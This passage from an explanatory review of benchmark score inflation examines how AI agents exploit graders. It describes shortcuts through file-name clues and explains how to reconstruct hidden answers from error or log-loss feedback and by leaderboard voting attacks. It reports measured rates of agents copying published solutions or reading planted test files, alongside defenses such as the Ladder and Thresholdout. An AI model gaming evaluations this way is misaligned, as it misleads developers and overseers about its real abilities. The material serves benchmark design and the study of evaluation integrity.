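| Assignment and complement | 1/2 | Close to random formulas | 4.8 | Polynomial |
| Weighted, *q* = 0.618 | 1/2 | Close to random formulas | 4.25 | Exponential |

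Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the number of variables, while exponential time multiplies by a roughly constant factor with each added variable. The WalkSAT entries come from running times measured on formulas with up to 600 variables, not from a proof.

With the original planting, zChaff needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer guesses than on random formulas without a planted answer, in tests with 1,000 or 3,000 variables and 20 to 60 clauses per variable. For Satz, another exhaustive solver, the planted formulas were about as hard as the unplanted ones. Satz always tries "false" first, so the imbalance between positive and negated literals doesn't influence its guesses. A planted benchmark could therefore rank zChaff far above Satz partly because zChaff responds to a side effect of the generator.

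Hiding the complement as well slowed WalkSAT a lot but left its running time polynomial. Jia and colleagues explain that once a few variables match one of the two hidden assignments by chance, neighboring variables start to favor the same one. Achlioptas and colleagues found that starting WalkSAT from an assignment that was already 75% correct made these formulas nearly as easy as those with one hidden assignment. On the original planted formulas with 5.5 clauses per variable, a simple vote produces a starting assignment that is almost as accurate.

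When *q* is below 0.618, most literals disagree with the hidden answer. With 200 variables and *q* = 0.4, WalkSAT became impractical above about five clauses per variable. These formulas mislead only solvers that favor each variable's majority sign. At *q* = 0.3, about 42% of literals agree with the answer, so an agent that had read the generator's code could choose the opposite of each majority sign and set about 73% of variables correctly at 5.5 clauses per variable. The balanced value, 0.618, is safer because neither following nor opposing the majority helps.

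Even balanced formulas keep a pattern in pairs of literals. When *q* = 0.618, exactly one of two literals from the same clause agrees with the hidden answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the signs were independent. A solver built to look for this pattern might gain an advantage that none of these experiments measured.

Some newer generators avoid planting an answer. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a language model several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a general rule that some objects break. The model must write one logical formula that picks out the exceptions, marking as few objects as possible. A solver checks any formula the model submits, so the generator doesn't need a target formula. The generator also uses counterexamples to eliminate shortcut formulas while it builds the task. Eleven models still fitted their answers to the worlds they could see. On new worlds, the number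 of excess exceptions roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the test, and in the strictest version many formulas stopped working.

### Clues in file names, folders and search results

A benchmark's file names, sort order and formatting can also point to the answer. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a coding agent repeatedly edits a model's scaffolding, which includes its prompts, memory and search rules, to raise a benchmark score. Developers usually check such edits on held-out tasks, which catches rules that work for only one task. But a rule like "open the files with short names first" can pass this check if the evidence tends to be in such files throughout the benchmark.

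To measure this, Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 accounting tasks. Each task has a question, such as what the difference is between two years' budgets, and twelve ledger documents with six records each. Two documents contain the figures needed, and the other ten are distractors with, for example, the wrong year, organization or approval status. The agent can make six calls to open documents, and each call shows three records. It can therefore see at most a quarter of the records, so it benefits from knowing where to look.

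The generator varied five features that have nothing to do with the accounts:

| Feature | Usual form in evidence documents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Short and early in the alphabet | Longer and late in the alphabet |
| Directory depth | Shallow | Deeper |
| Search rank | Early in the results of a broad search | Late |
| Position of the relevant records | Among the first three records | Among the last three |
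| Format | Markdown table with a fixed order | CSV or labeled values |

In the released version, for each feature, 7/8 of the evidence documents and half of the distractors had the usual form, such as a short name. An average task therefore had 1.75 evidence documents and five distractors with short names. A short name raised the chance that a document contained evidence from 2/12, or 17%, to 1.75/6.75, or 26%. A long name lowered it to 0.25/5.25, or about 5%.

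A neutral version of the benchmark kept every question, record and answer but balanced the features so that no feature or combination of features indicated where the evidence was. Each score below comes from 208 tasks that the editing agents hadn't used, with three runs per task. Gains are in percentage points over the original scaffolding.

| Scaffolding | Score, released version | Score, neutral version | Gain, released version | Gain, neutral version |
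|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% | | |
| Edited by HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| Edited by CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | +5.3 | +23.1 |

HarnessEvolve, an existing method, checks its edits on held-out tasks. About three quarters of its gain disappeared in the neutral version, which removed the clues, although the accounting was the same. A developer who saw only the released scores would choose HarnessEvolve over CHASE, even though CHASE scored 20 points higher in the neutral version.

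Part of the original scaffolding's 67-point drop reflects a harder search rather than score inflation. In the neutral version, one of the two evidence documents always has its relevant records in the second half, which takes an extra call to reach. In the released version, this is true of only a quarter of tasks. Comparing gains reduces the effect of this difference, because a change that hurts the original and edited scaffolding equally cancels out.

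CHASE, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, looks for such clues while the scaffolding is still changing. After each round of edits, a second agent suggests changes to the benchmark's presentation, such as a different order of search results. A program checks that the questions, answers, document contents, tools and scoring rule stay the same. The method then measures how much of the gain disappears:

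$$\Delta = (S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{original}})_{\text{released}} - (S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{original}})_{\text{changed}}$$

HarnessEvolve's gain on Syn-Ledger falls from about 11.7 points to 3.0 on the neutral version, a loss (Δ) of about 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.9). When CHASE finds a promising change during its search, it tests that change again on fresh tasks. If the loss is large enough, later edits must have a gain under that change that is within five points of their gain without it.

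For this test, we need to distinguish learning the task from exploiting its presentation. In Zhu and colleagues' example of a multiple-choice test, writing "Answer: C" in the form the grader expects is ordinary adaptation, while choosing C because the correct answer is often third is a shortcut. The distinction also depends on where people will use the agent. If every real document of a certain kind has its units above the table, it makes sense for the agent to look there.

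### Weaker evidence from ordinary benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues put the correlations into Syn-Ledger on purpose, much as Thaman planted shortcuts to measure how often agents take them. They also tried CHASE on other people's benchmarks, where the results are less clear.

OfficeQA asks questions about US Treasury documents, in which the line after a statement such as "in millions of dollars" begins a table 95% of the time. One edited scaffolding gained 8.2 points on 49 questions, but it scored 5.1 points below the original after the format of the search results changed. The second agent had suspected that the scaffolding relied on the usual position of units and notes, but the change only moved the retrieved text into a differently named field, without reordering it. When Zhu and colleagues also moved the notes above the tables, the score stayed the same. The scaffolding was clearly sensitive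 to the format, but its reliance on the position of the notes is still a guess.

On FinanceBench, which covers company filings, a gain shrank by 9.8 points after every search result was tagged as having its boundary offset by ten lines, although the text hadn't changed. An agent could reasonably take such a tag seriously, so the lower score doesn't prove that the earlier gain came from a shortcut.

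The last test used 21 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2. When the issues had different formatting and the fields in the tool output came in reverse order, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE's fell from 11.4 to 10.5. With so few tasks, the confidence intervals for the differences between the two methods include zero. These results give developers a reason to vary a benchmark's presentation, but they don't show how much surface clues inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks.

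### Settings that reveal the form of the answer

A task's settings can also narrow down the answer without pointing to a particular file. Shao and colleagues give the example of a setting that contains the true number of clusters. Clustering means dividing unlabeled data into groups, and deciding how many groups there are can be a large part of the work.

Clustering benchmarks often provide the number of clusters openly. *G-NAC* (2026) tests its proposed clustering method on 73 tasks, each with a data table and a requested number of clusters from 2 to 50. Some datasets have more than one valid number of clusters, and each number becomes a separate task. Without the number, the grader could mark a reasonable grouping wrong because it didn't match the expected one. Providing the number is fair if the benchmark claims to measure how well a method groups data into a given number of clusters,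 but it would undermine a claim that an agent can discover how many groups the data contain.

In AutoLab's data-selection task, an agent can use source labels to pick examples of following instructions without reading them, but the resulting model may really become better at following instructions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoLab* that they told an agent to find shortcuts, then patched or removed any task it could solve without genuinely improving the target measure. That check could miss the labels, because an agent that uses them may improve the measure. Rerunning the task without the labels would show how much they help. Any gain from them would count as score inflation only if the task was meant to test whether the agent can recognize useful examples from their text.

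AutoLab's `bm25_search_go` task reveals more of the method, because it shows the structure of the reference solution's index. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. The task also uses a document collection with a fixed shape. An agent could copy the index design and tune its program to that collection without working out which design suits the data.

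AutoLab's scoring rule gives some idea of what this could be worth. For tasks that reward speed, Xu and colleagues calculate the score as

$$s = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where *m* is the agent's running time, *m_B* is the time of the slow program that the agent starts with, and *m_R* is the time of the reference solution. If the starting program takes 10 seconds and the reference takes 1 second, an agent that matches the reference scores 0.5. If the search task uses this rule, an agent could earn up to half the marks by reproducing a design that the task had already described.

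We don't know how much the audited agent gained from the disclosed structure. Shao and colleagues found that its program was compatible with genuine system design, and the same agent has no score without that structure. A designer could measure the effect by withholding the description of the index and varying the size and shape of the document collection between runs.

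## Working out hidden answers from scores and error messages

A grader's replies can reveal the hidden answers even if the agent can't access those answers or the grader's code. Because every score depends on the answers, an agent that can submit work repeatedly may be able to choose submissions whose scores together rule out every possible set of answers but one.

### How a few scores determine an answer

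Suppose a task asks for a number, and the grader returns the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the hidden answer. The agent predicts 0 and gets an error of 7, so the answer is 7 or −7. It then predicts 1. An error of 6 means the answer is 7, and an error of 8 means it is −7. If the grader returns a separate error for each of 1,000 cases, the agent can find every answer with two submissions, one of all zeros and one of all ones.

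Returning only the average error slows the agent down but doesn't stop it. Say there are 50 cases with answers between 0 and 10. The agent predicts 0 for every case, then changes one prediction to 10. If the answer to that case is 3.2, the error for that case rises from 3.2 to 6.8, so the total error rises by 3.6. Since 3.6 = 10 − 2 × 3.2, the agent can solve for the answer. Finding all 50 answers takes about 50 submissions instead of two.

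If the grader returns only accuracy on yes-or-no labels, the agent can find the labels by changing one prediction at a time. Accuracy rises if the new prediction is right and falls if it is wrong, so each submission reveals one label. Faster methods exist, but each score provides at most about 12 bits of information because accuracy on 4,000 labels has only 4,001 possible values. An agent with no other information therefore needs at least 335 submissions to be sure of all 4,000 labels.

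Scores that grade probabilities can reveal several labels at once. Log loss, a common example, charges −ln *p* when the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "no", where *p* is the predicted probability of "yes". A "no" therefore costs ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) more than a "yes". The agent can choose three probabilities that make these extra costs 1, 2 and 4:

| Example | Predicted probability of "yes" | Extra loss if the label is "no" |
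|---|---|---|
| First | 0.731 | 1 |
| Second | 0.881 | 2 |
| Third | 0.982 | 4 |

The agent predicts 0.5 for everything else, which adds the same penalty whatever the labels are. After it subtracts the known penalties from the total, a whole number from 0 to 7 remains, and each number corresponds to one combination of labels. For example, 5 = 1 + 4 means that the first and third labels are "no" and the second is "yes".

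Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used log-loss scores to recover labels in small batches in a real cancer-screening contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The precision of the submitted probabilities limits how many labels each batch can contain. Whitehill reached a log loss of 0.00000 in the first stage and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a classifier.

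Error messages can reveal more than scores. Suppose an agent in the invented log task has fifteen candidate IDs, twelve of them correct. If the checking command only counts correct IDs, the agent may need about fourteen checks to find the three wrong ones. Three error messages are enough if the command prints the first ID that doesn't belong.

### A lookup table for a fluid dynamics task

*EdgeBench* reports that an agent reconstructed hidden answers during the benchmark's development. The task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge returned the absolute error for each hidden case. The agent used these errors as equations to solve for the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a lookup table that scored 1.000, while the best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165.

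Shao and colleagues use these two scores to calculate a score inflation, G, of 0.835. This figure may be a little too high, because an agent that spent 400 submissions improving a physical model might have scored more than 0.165. But the lookup table would be useless for any new case, so its perfect score isn't evidence of skill at fluid dynamics.

Two submissions would have been enough if each case had a single target and the judge reported exact errors. *EdgeBench* doesn't explain why the agent made so many submissions. Perhaps each error combined several predicted quantities, or the agent tried other approaches first.

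The developers found this case while building and stress-testing tasks, and they revised or excluded the affected tasks, so it isn't part of the benchmark's published results. There is little sign of the same behavior elsewhere. Shao and colleagues audited AutoLab and found that none of its 36 tasks revealed hidden information through repeated grader responses. Across all the audits with complete records, they attributed none of the 352 misleading runs to this kind of leak.

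The AutoLab result is fairly strong evidence about AutoLab because the audit covered every task. The count of zero in the 352 runs is weaker evidence, since Shao and colleagues rate this kind of exploit among the hardest to detect. The submitted code can look ordinary, so an auditor has to compare many submissions to see what the agent did. The cases they built to test their method included a seed search, column order and a cache, but not reconstruction from feedback.

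### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Researchers studied this problem in machine-learning competitions years before agents took benchmarks. In a typical competition, contestants receive unlabeled test examples and submit predictions many times. A public leaderboard scores each submission against some of the labels, and the organizers use the rest for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the examples:

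1. Submit many random lists of labels.
2. Keep each list that gets at least half of the public labels right.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

They tested it with 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public score. A random list gets about 50% of the 4,000 right, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The lists that do better than half average about 50.63%. That is a tiny advantage, but it adds up when many lists vote. With *k* random submissions and *n* public labels, the final submission's public accuracy is roughly

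$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier for 3-SAT. After 400 submissions, about 200 lists remain, and the vote gets about 57% of the public labels right.

The next table compares voting with changing one label at a time, using this formula. The agent doesn't know which 4,000 labels are public, so two thirds of its single changes don't affect the score.

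| Submissions | Public accuracy, one label at a time | Public accuracy, voting | Accuracy on the other 8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 50% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 83.6% | 50% |

Voting is better for an agent with a limited number of submissions, and it still works when scores are rounded. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is about 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Rounding to two decimal places changes a score by at most 0.005, although this would usually hide the effect of changing a single label.

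A contestant could do something similar without meaning to cheat, by trying many small changes to a model, keeping those that raise the public score and combining them. This selects partly for changes that match the public labels by luck.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defense is to release a new score only when a submission is clearly better than the previous best. The organizer chooses a step size, η, and the Ladder handles each submission as follows:

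1. It calculates the loss, which here is the fraction of labels that are wrong.
2. If the loss is more than η below the best score released so far, it rounds the loss to the nearest multiple of η and releases it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, it releases the old best score again.

With η = 0.01, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual loss | Loss needed for a new score | Score released |
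|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | any | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.498 | below 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.494 | below 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.487 | below 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.489 | below 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.470 | below 0.48 | 0.47 |

The second and third submissions were slightly better than the first, but the contestant can't tell. The voting attack needs exactly that information.

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error by comparing the released score with the true loss of the best submission so far, meaning its expected loss on new examples from the same source. The error is the largest gap between the two at any point in the competition. With a suitable step size, the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

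$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however the contestant chooses the submissions. The cube root comes from a compromise over the step size. Rounding adds an error of about η. A smaller η reduces that error but lets the Ladder release more scores, up to about 1/η in total, and each gives the contestant another chance to fit the public labels. This fitting adds an error of about √(log(*kn*)/(η*n*)). The two errors are equal when η³ is about log(*kn*)/*n*.

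On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting attack causes an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, going from 400 to 40,000 submissions multiplies that expression by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 10%.

But the guarantee is weak for a small benchmark. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full formula can't rule out an error of 0.2 with 95% confidence, while the voting attack gains only about 0.07. Their experiment is better evidence at this size. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the variation between submissions, and they changed the attack to work better against it, but the released score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of *k* random guesses. No leaderboard can remove that luck entirely, and Blum and Hardt prove that some error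 of the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*) is unavoidable.

They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. Contestants had done little overfitting in that competition, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't distort rankings that are already reliable.

A contestant with several accounts can get around some of this protection, because the simplest version keeps a separate best score for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many labels as one. The same problem would arise if ten copies of an agent had separate access to a judge and shared what they learned. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps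 one record for each place on the leaderboard, regardless of who submits.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only the best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address a broader problem, in which an analyst wants to check many different findings against the same held-out data. The analyst also has a training set from the same source. Their method, Thresholdout, compares the two sets for each question, such as how often a classifier is right:

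1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

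An analyst whose findings hold up on new data can ask a huge number of questions, because agreement between the training and held-out sets reveals very little about the held-out data. Each finding that fails uses up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

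The first test of Thresholdout used data with nothing to learn. Each example had 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, and the training and held-out sets had 10,000 examples each. The analyst picked features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. An ordinary held-out test gave an accuracy of over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second test, 20 features were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both tests used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover them.

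*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents a similar task, with 50 random features, coin-toss labels and a program that scored their predictions on a public test set. Two AI judges classified 11.7% and 21.0% of the runs as reward hacking, an average of 16.3%, compared with averages of 82.5% and 72.5% on two tasks with other shortcuts. The judges disagreed more on this task than on the others. In the runs classified as reward hacking, median accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on held-out data than on the public test. These results can't show how often agents infer labels from scores, because the agents could also read the public labels in a file, although their instructions forbade it.

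The Ladder and Thresholdout would offer little protection for a task with only a few hidden cases, because both protect averages over large random samples. Thresholdout also needs training data that resemble the hidden data. Both methods suit a benchmark with thousands of generated instances better than one with a single simulation to reproduce.

### Limiting feedback when the benchmark measures learning

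After the fluid dynamics case, *EdgeBench* reduced or aggregated feedback that could reveal hidden targets, limited the number of submissions and required a wait between them. It acknowledges that these measures don't stop every adaptive attack.

The measures work better together than separately. In the earlier example with 50 cases, reporting an average instead of separate errors raises the number of submissions needed from two to about 50, which is still far below 400. If submissions are also limited to 20, the same method would reveal fewer than 20 of the 50 answers. A waiting period alone still allows many submissions. The 120-second wait in one *EdgeBench* task allows about 360 in 12 hours, which in Blum and Hardt's set-up would be enough to raise public accuracy from 50% to nearly 57%.

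Stricter limits on feedback would interfere with *EdgeBench*'s purpose of measuring learning over time. *EdgeBench* argues that a benchmark without rich feedback can't measure such learning and leaves agents guessing at what it rewards. Engineers and scientists also learn from test failures and unexpected results.

In the task with the 120-second wait, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. The judge gave separate scores for five parts of the work, including the waveforms at two detectors and the motion of the two black holes. The agent made 224 submissions, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Only 27 submissions improved the best score by 0.1 points or more. The largest gain came after the separate scores showed that the motion of the black holes was the weakest part. The agent concentrated on the mass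 calibration, and in 17 submissions the score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0. The problem would have been much harder to find from a total score alone.

Shao and colleagues don't count this kind of tuning as misleading unless there is evidence that the agent fitted its work directly to the graded answers or used another shortcut. This rule is sensible but hard to apply when the target never changes. Late in the run, the agent made small corrections that raised one waveform's score from about 47 to 95. These may have improved the analysis in general or only brought it closer to one hidden curve. Scoring the agent on a second signal, for which it had received no feedback, would help show which.

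The same uncertainty affects one of *EdgeBench*'s tests of whether agents learn. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent gained from more than having several chances to get lucky. But an agent that works continuously can learn about the judge's particular cases as well as get better at the task, and it loses both gains when it restarts.

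Scoring the final program once on new cases, as suggested earlier for NetHack, would avoid much of this conflict. A lookup table would fail on a new set of fluid flows, while a better physical model would keep its advantage. Whitehill likewise recommends ranking contestants only on data that the scoring system has never used for feedback. *EdgeBench* already hides some scores from the agent, but this doesn't help if they come from the same cases as the feedback.

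A task generator can easily produce a second set of cases, but a second set is harder to find for a task built around a single historical event, such as the first gravitational-wave detection. The designer of such a task could use simulated signals for the final test, though an agent's score on those may be a weaker measure of how well it can analyze real data.

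## How often agents take the shortcut

Four experiments from 2026 measured how often agents exploit a benchmark when a shortcut is available. When agents were not told to avoid shortcuts, the rates ranged from 0% to 79%, depending on the model and the tasks.

### Four sets of tasks

Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. These included the log task in which o3 copied a leftover index. The agents had no network access, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. The most common exploits were skipping or faking a required step (31%) and using leaked information (24%).

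*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) made the shortcut more obvious by adding a folder named `admin`, containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A monitor recorded every access to these files. Five models attempted every task under each of five instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs.

Prasad and colleagues put the shortcuts in the data itself. Seven agents worked on three machine-learning tasks, with about 180 runs each. In half the runs, the agents had an extra rule against relying on shortcuts.

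In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench, without adding any shortcuts. The models had web access, and the puzzles come from past competitions, so agents could find solutions online. The researchers ran each model on each puzzle once under each of three instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts. The analysis excludes 23 transcripts from a set of runs in which Grok 4.20 stopped without attempting the puzzles.

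The table shows the rates when nobody had told the agents to avoid shortcuts.

| Tasks | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step work with files | 13 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Terminal tasks with a solution folder | 5 | 22.7% (Kimi K3) | 47.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Data with statistical shortcuts | 7 | 20.5% (Kimi K2.5) | 78.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
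| Hacking puzzles with web access | 22 | 0% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 65.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Some low rates have little to do with honesty. DeepSeek-R1-0528 didn't cheat on the puzzles, but it didn't solve any either. Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and excluding those runs raises its rate across both instructions from 20.8% to 46.8%. Given the number of runs, the two Claude models with no exploits in Thaman's tests could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%.

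By December 2026, newer models had superseded all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these experiments.

### A shortcut in the data

The highest rate for any task, 82.5%, comes from one of Prasad and colleagues' prediction tasks. Its samples come in groups with a common source, such as several readings from one device. Prasad and colleagues call each source an entity. The agent has to predict a number, *y*, for each sample:

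$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is a list of 50 features and β is a fixed set of weights, so the first term is the part of *y* that an agent can learn from the features. The entity offset, *b_e*, is a random amount that the generator adds to every sample from entity *e*, and the features contain no information about it. But each entity has four samples in the training data and one in the public test set, so an agent can average the four known values to get a prediction that includes the offset.

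The features account for about 40% of the variance in *y*, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. If the total variance is 1, the typical errors (root mean square) are roughly as follows:

| Method | Error on the public test | Error on new entities |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal regression on the features | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average of the entity's four training values | √0.25 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Regression plus an estimated offset | about 0.50 | 0.77 |

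The regression's error comes from the offset and the noise, whose variances add up to 0.6. The average's error comes only from noise, with a variance of 0.2 from the test sample and 0.05 from the noise left after averaging the four training values. A new entity has no training values to average, so the table's figure is for an agent that predicts the overall mean.

The 82.5% figure may include some defensible solutions. The third method would probably count as reward hacking here, because the AI judges looked for solutions that used the overlap or did much worse on hidden data. But statisticians often estimate group offsets this way, and it makes sense if the finished model will be used on the same devices. The method also predicts new entities as well as the honest regression does, and in half the runs nobody had told the agents that new entities mattered.

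The other half are better evidence, because the extra rule listed entity overlap among the invalid shortcuts. Across all three tasks, the rule reduced reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

In the second task, each test sample has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value, and agents exploited them in 72.5% of runs. In the third, the coin-toss task described earlier, the rate was 16.3%. The overall figure of 57.1% is the average of the three, so it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Without the coin-toss task, it would be 77.5%.

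### Cheating on puzzles that a model can solve

In the baseline runs on the hacking puzzles, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of all tasks, usually by searching the web for a published solution. They passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues count only the other 132 passes as solved, which lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes did not involve cheating, so by this measure cheating inflated its score fivefold.

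But this assumes that a model couldn't have solved the puzzles on which it cheated. When instructed to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 had nine clean passes. Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from eight to 20, one more than its baseline total including cheating. The next table leaves out Grok 4.20, which has no valid runs under that instruction.

| Passes counted, 21 models | Share of attempts |
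|---|---|
| Baseline, all passes | 42.4% |
| Baseline, clean passes only | 26.9% |
| Told to solve legitimately, clean passes only | 36.0% |

The clean score under the instruction is a better estimate of what the models could do without cheating. Using it lowers the estimate of score inflation, G, from 15.5 to about 6 percentage points. This matches the results for copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, where agents also took the shortcut much more often than they needed it.

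### Why the rates differ so widely

How often a model takes a shortcut depends a lot on where the shortcut is. With web access, Opus 4.8 cheated on 65.2% of the hacking puzzles and often copied published fixes in Jain's SWE-bench Pro runs. In *Coding or Cheating?*, it worked on 20 hard coding tasks with the network blocked and no future commits in the repository. It made almost no attempt to find an existing answer there, while nearly all the other models searched anyway. The paper concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but the results with web access suggest otherwise.

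Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks that measure cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie, which also tests coding agents. The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks, since GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated the least on ImpossibleBench.

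The rates vary partly because Thaman scores most steps of a task separately, while Roth and colleagues count whole tasks. At o3's rate of 11.8% of steps, an agent would take at least one shortcut in about 53% of six-step tasks (1 − 0.882⁶), assuming the steps are independent. Thaman's low rates may therefore be closer than they look to the higher rates for the solution folder.

Definitions of cheating also differ between the experiments. Kouremetis and colleagues count a search for a published solution even if the agent finds nothing. CAISI's audit of Cybench, which found far less cheating, counted only successful solutions. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, reports three rates, any of which could reasonably be called a cheating rate. The first counts any questionable behavior, such as looking for solution files. The second counts only strategies for passing the checks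 without making the intended repair, and the third counts only those strategies that succeeded.

Roth and colleagues' monitor is reliable in that it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it counts every access to the planted files, so it would classify an agent that searched the whole workspace for a word as a hacker, even if the agent ignored the solution.

Agents may also not know that a file is off limits. Roth and colleagues put a note in the folder to discourage agents from exploring it, but the note only explains that the solutions and tests are there to validate the benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, and the monitor recorded a hack even though the model reported reading them in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

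In Thaman's transcripts, 72% of exploit episodes from models that reveal their reasoning included an explicit rationale, and the agents typically described the shortcut as efficient. One agent reasoned that checking a metadata folder first would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, agents questioned the validity of their own method in only 16.6% of the runs that both judges labeled as reward hacking.

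### Harder tasks and longer runs

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Thaman attributes the rise to shortcuts becoming more attractive when the honest solution gets more complicated.

Longer runs might explain much of the rise, though. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so agents had almost twice as many chances to find a shortcut. If the chance of an exploit were the same at every call, a model with an exploit rate of *p* on standard tasks would have a rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(23/12) on hard ones.

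| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

This calculation is rough because the medians come from all the models together, but it can account for the whole increase in the four models with the highest rates here. The other three rose by about two to three points more than expected, which fits Thaman's explanation better. Rises this small aren't statistically significant for a single model, although the overall pattern is.

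Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks, which they defined as those that took models longer to solve. But in half of the runs with hacking, the first hack came in the first quarter of the run, so many of these agents hadn't spent long trying to solve the task honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, models usually began honestly and looked for an existing answer when they got stuck. The difference may be that Roth and colleagues' folder was easy to find, while the agents in *Coding or Cheating?* had to search for an answer that wasn't there.

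More data can make an honest solution easier. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks, reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 samples to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because agents could learn more from the features. The rate didn't fall on the entity task, where averaging an entity's known values was still the easiest way to score highly.

### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, which can include looking for leaked answers. *Coding or Cheating?* proposes this as the cause of the behavior it observed but does not test the explanation.

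Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took them in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four groups of tasks.

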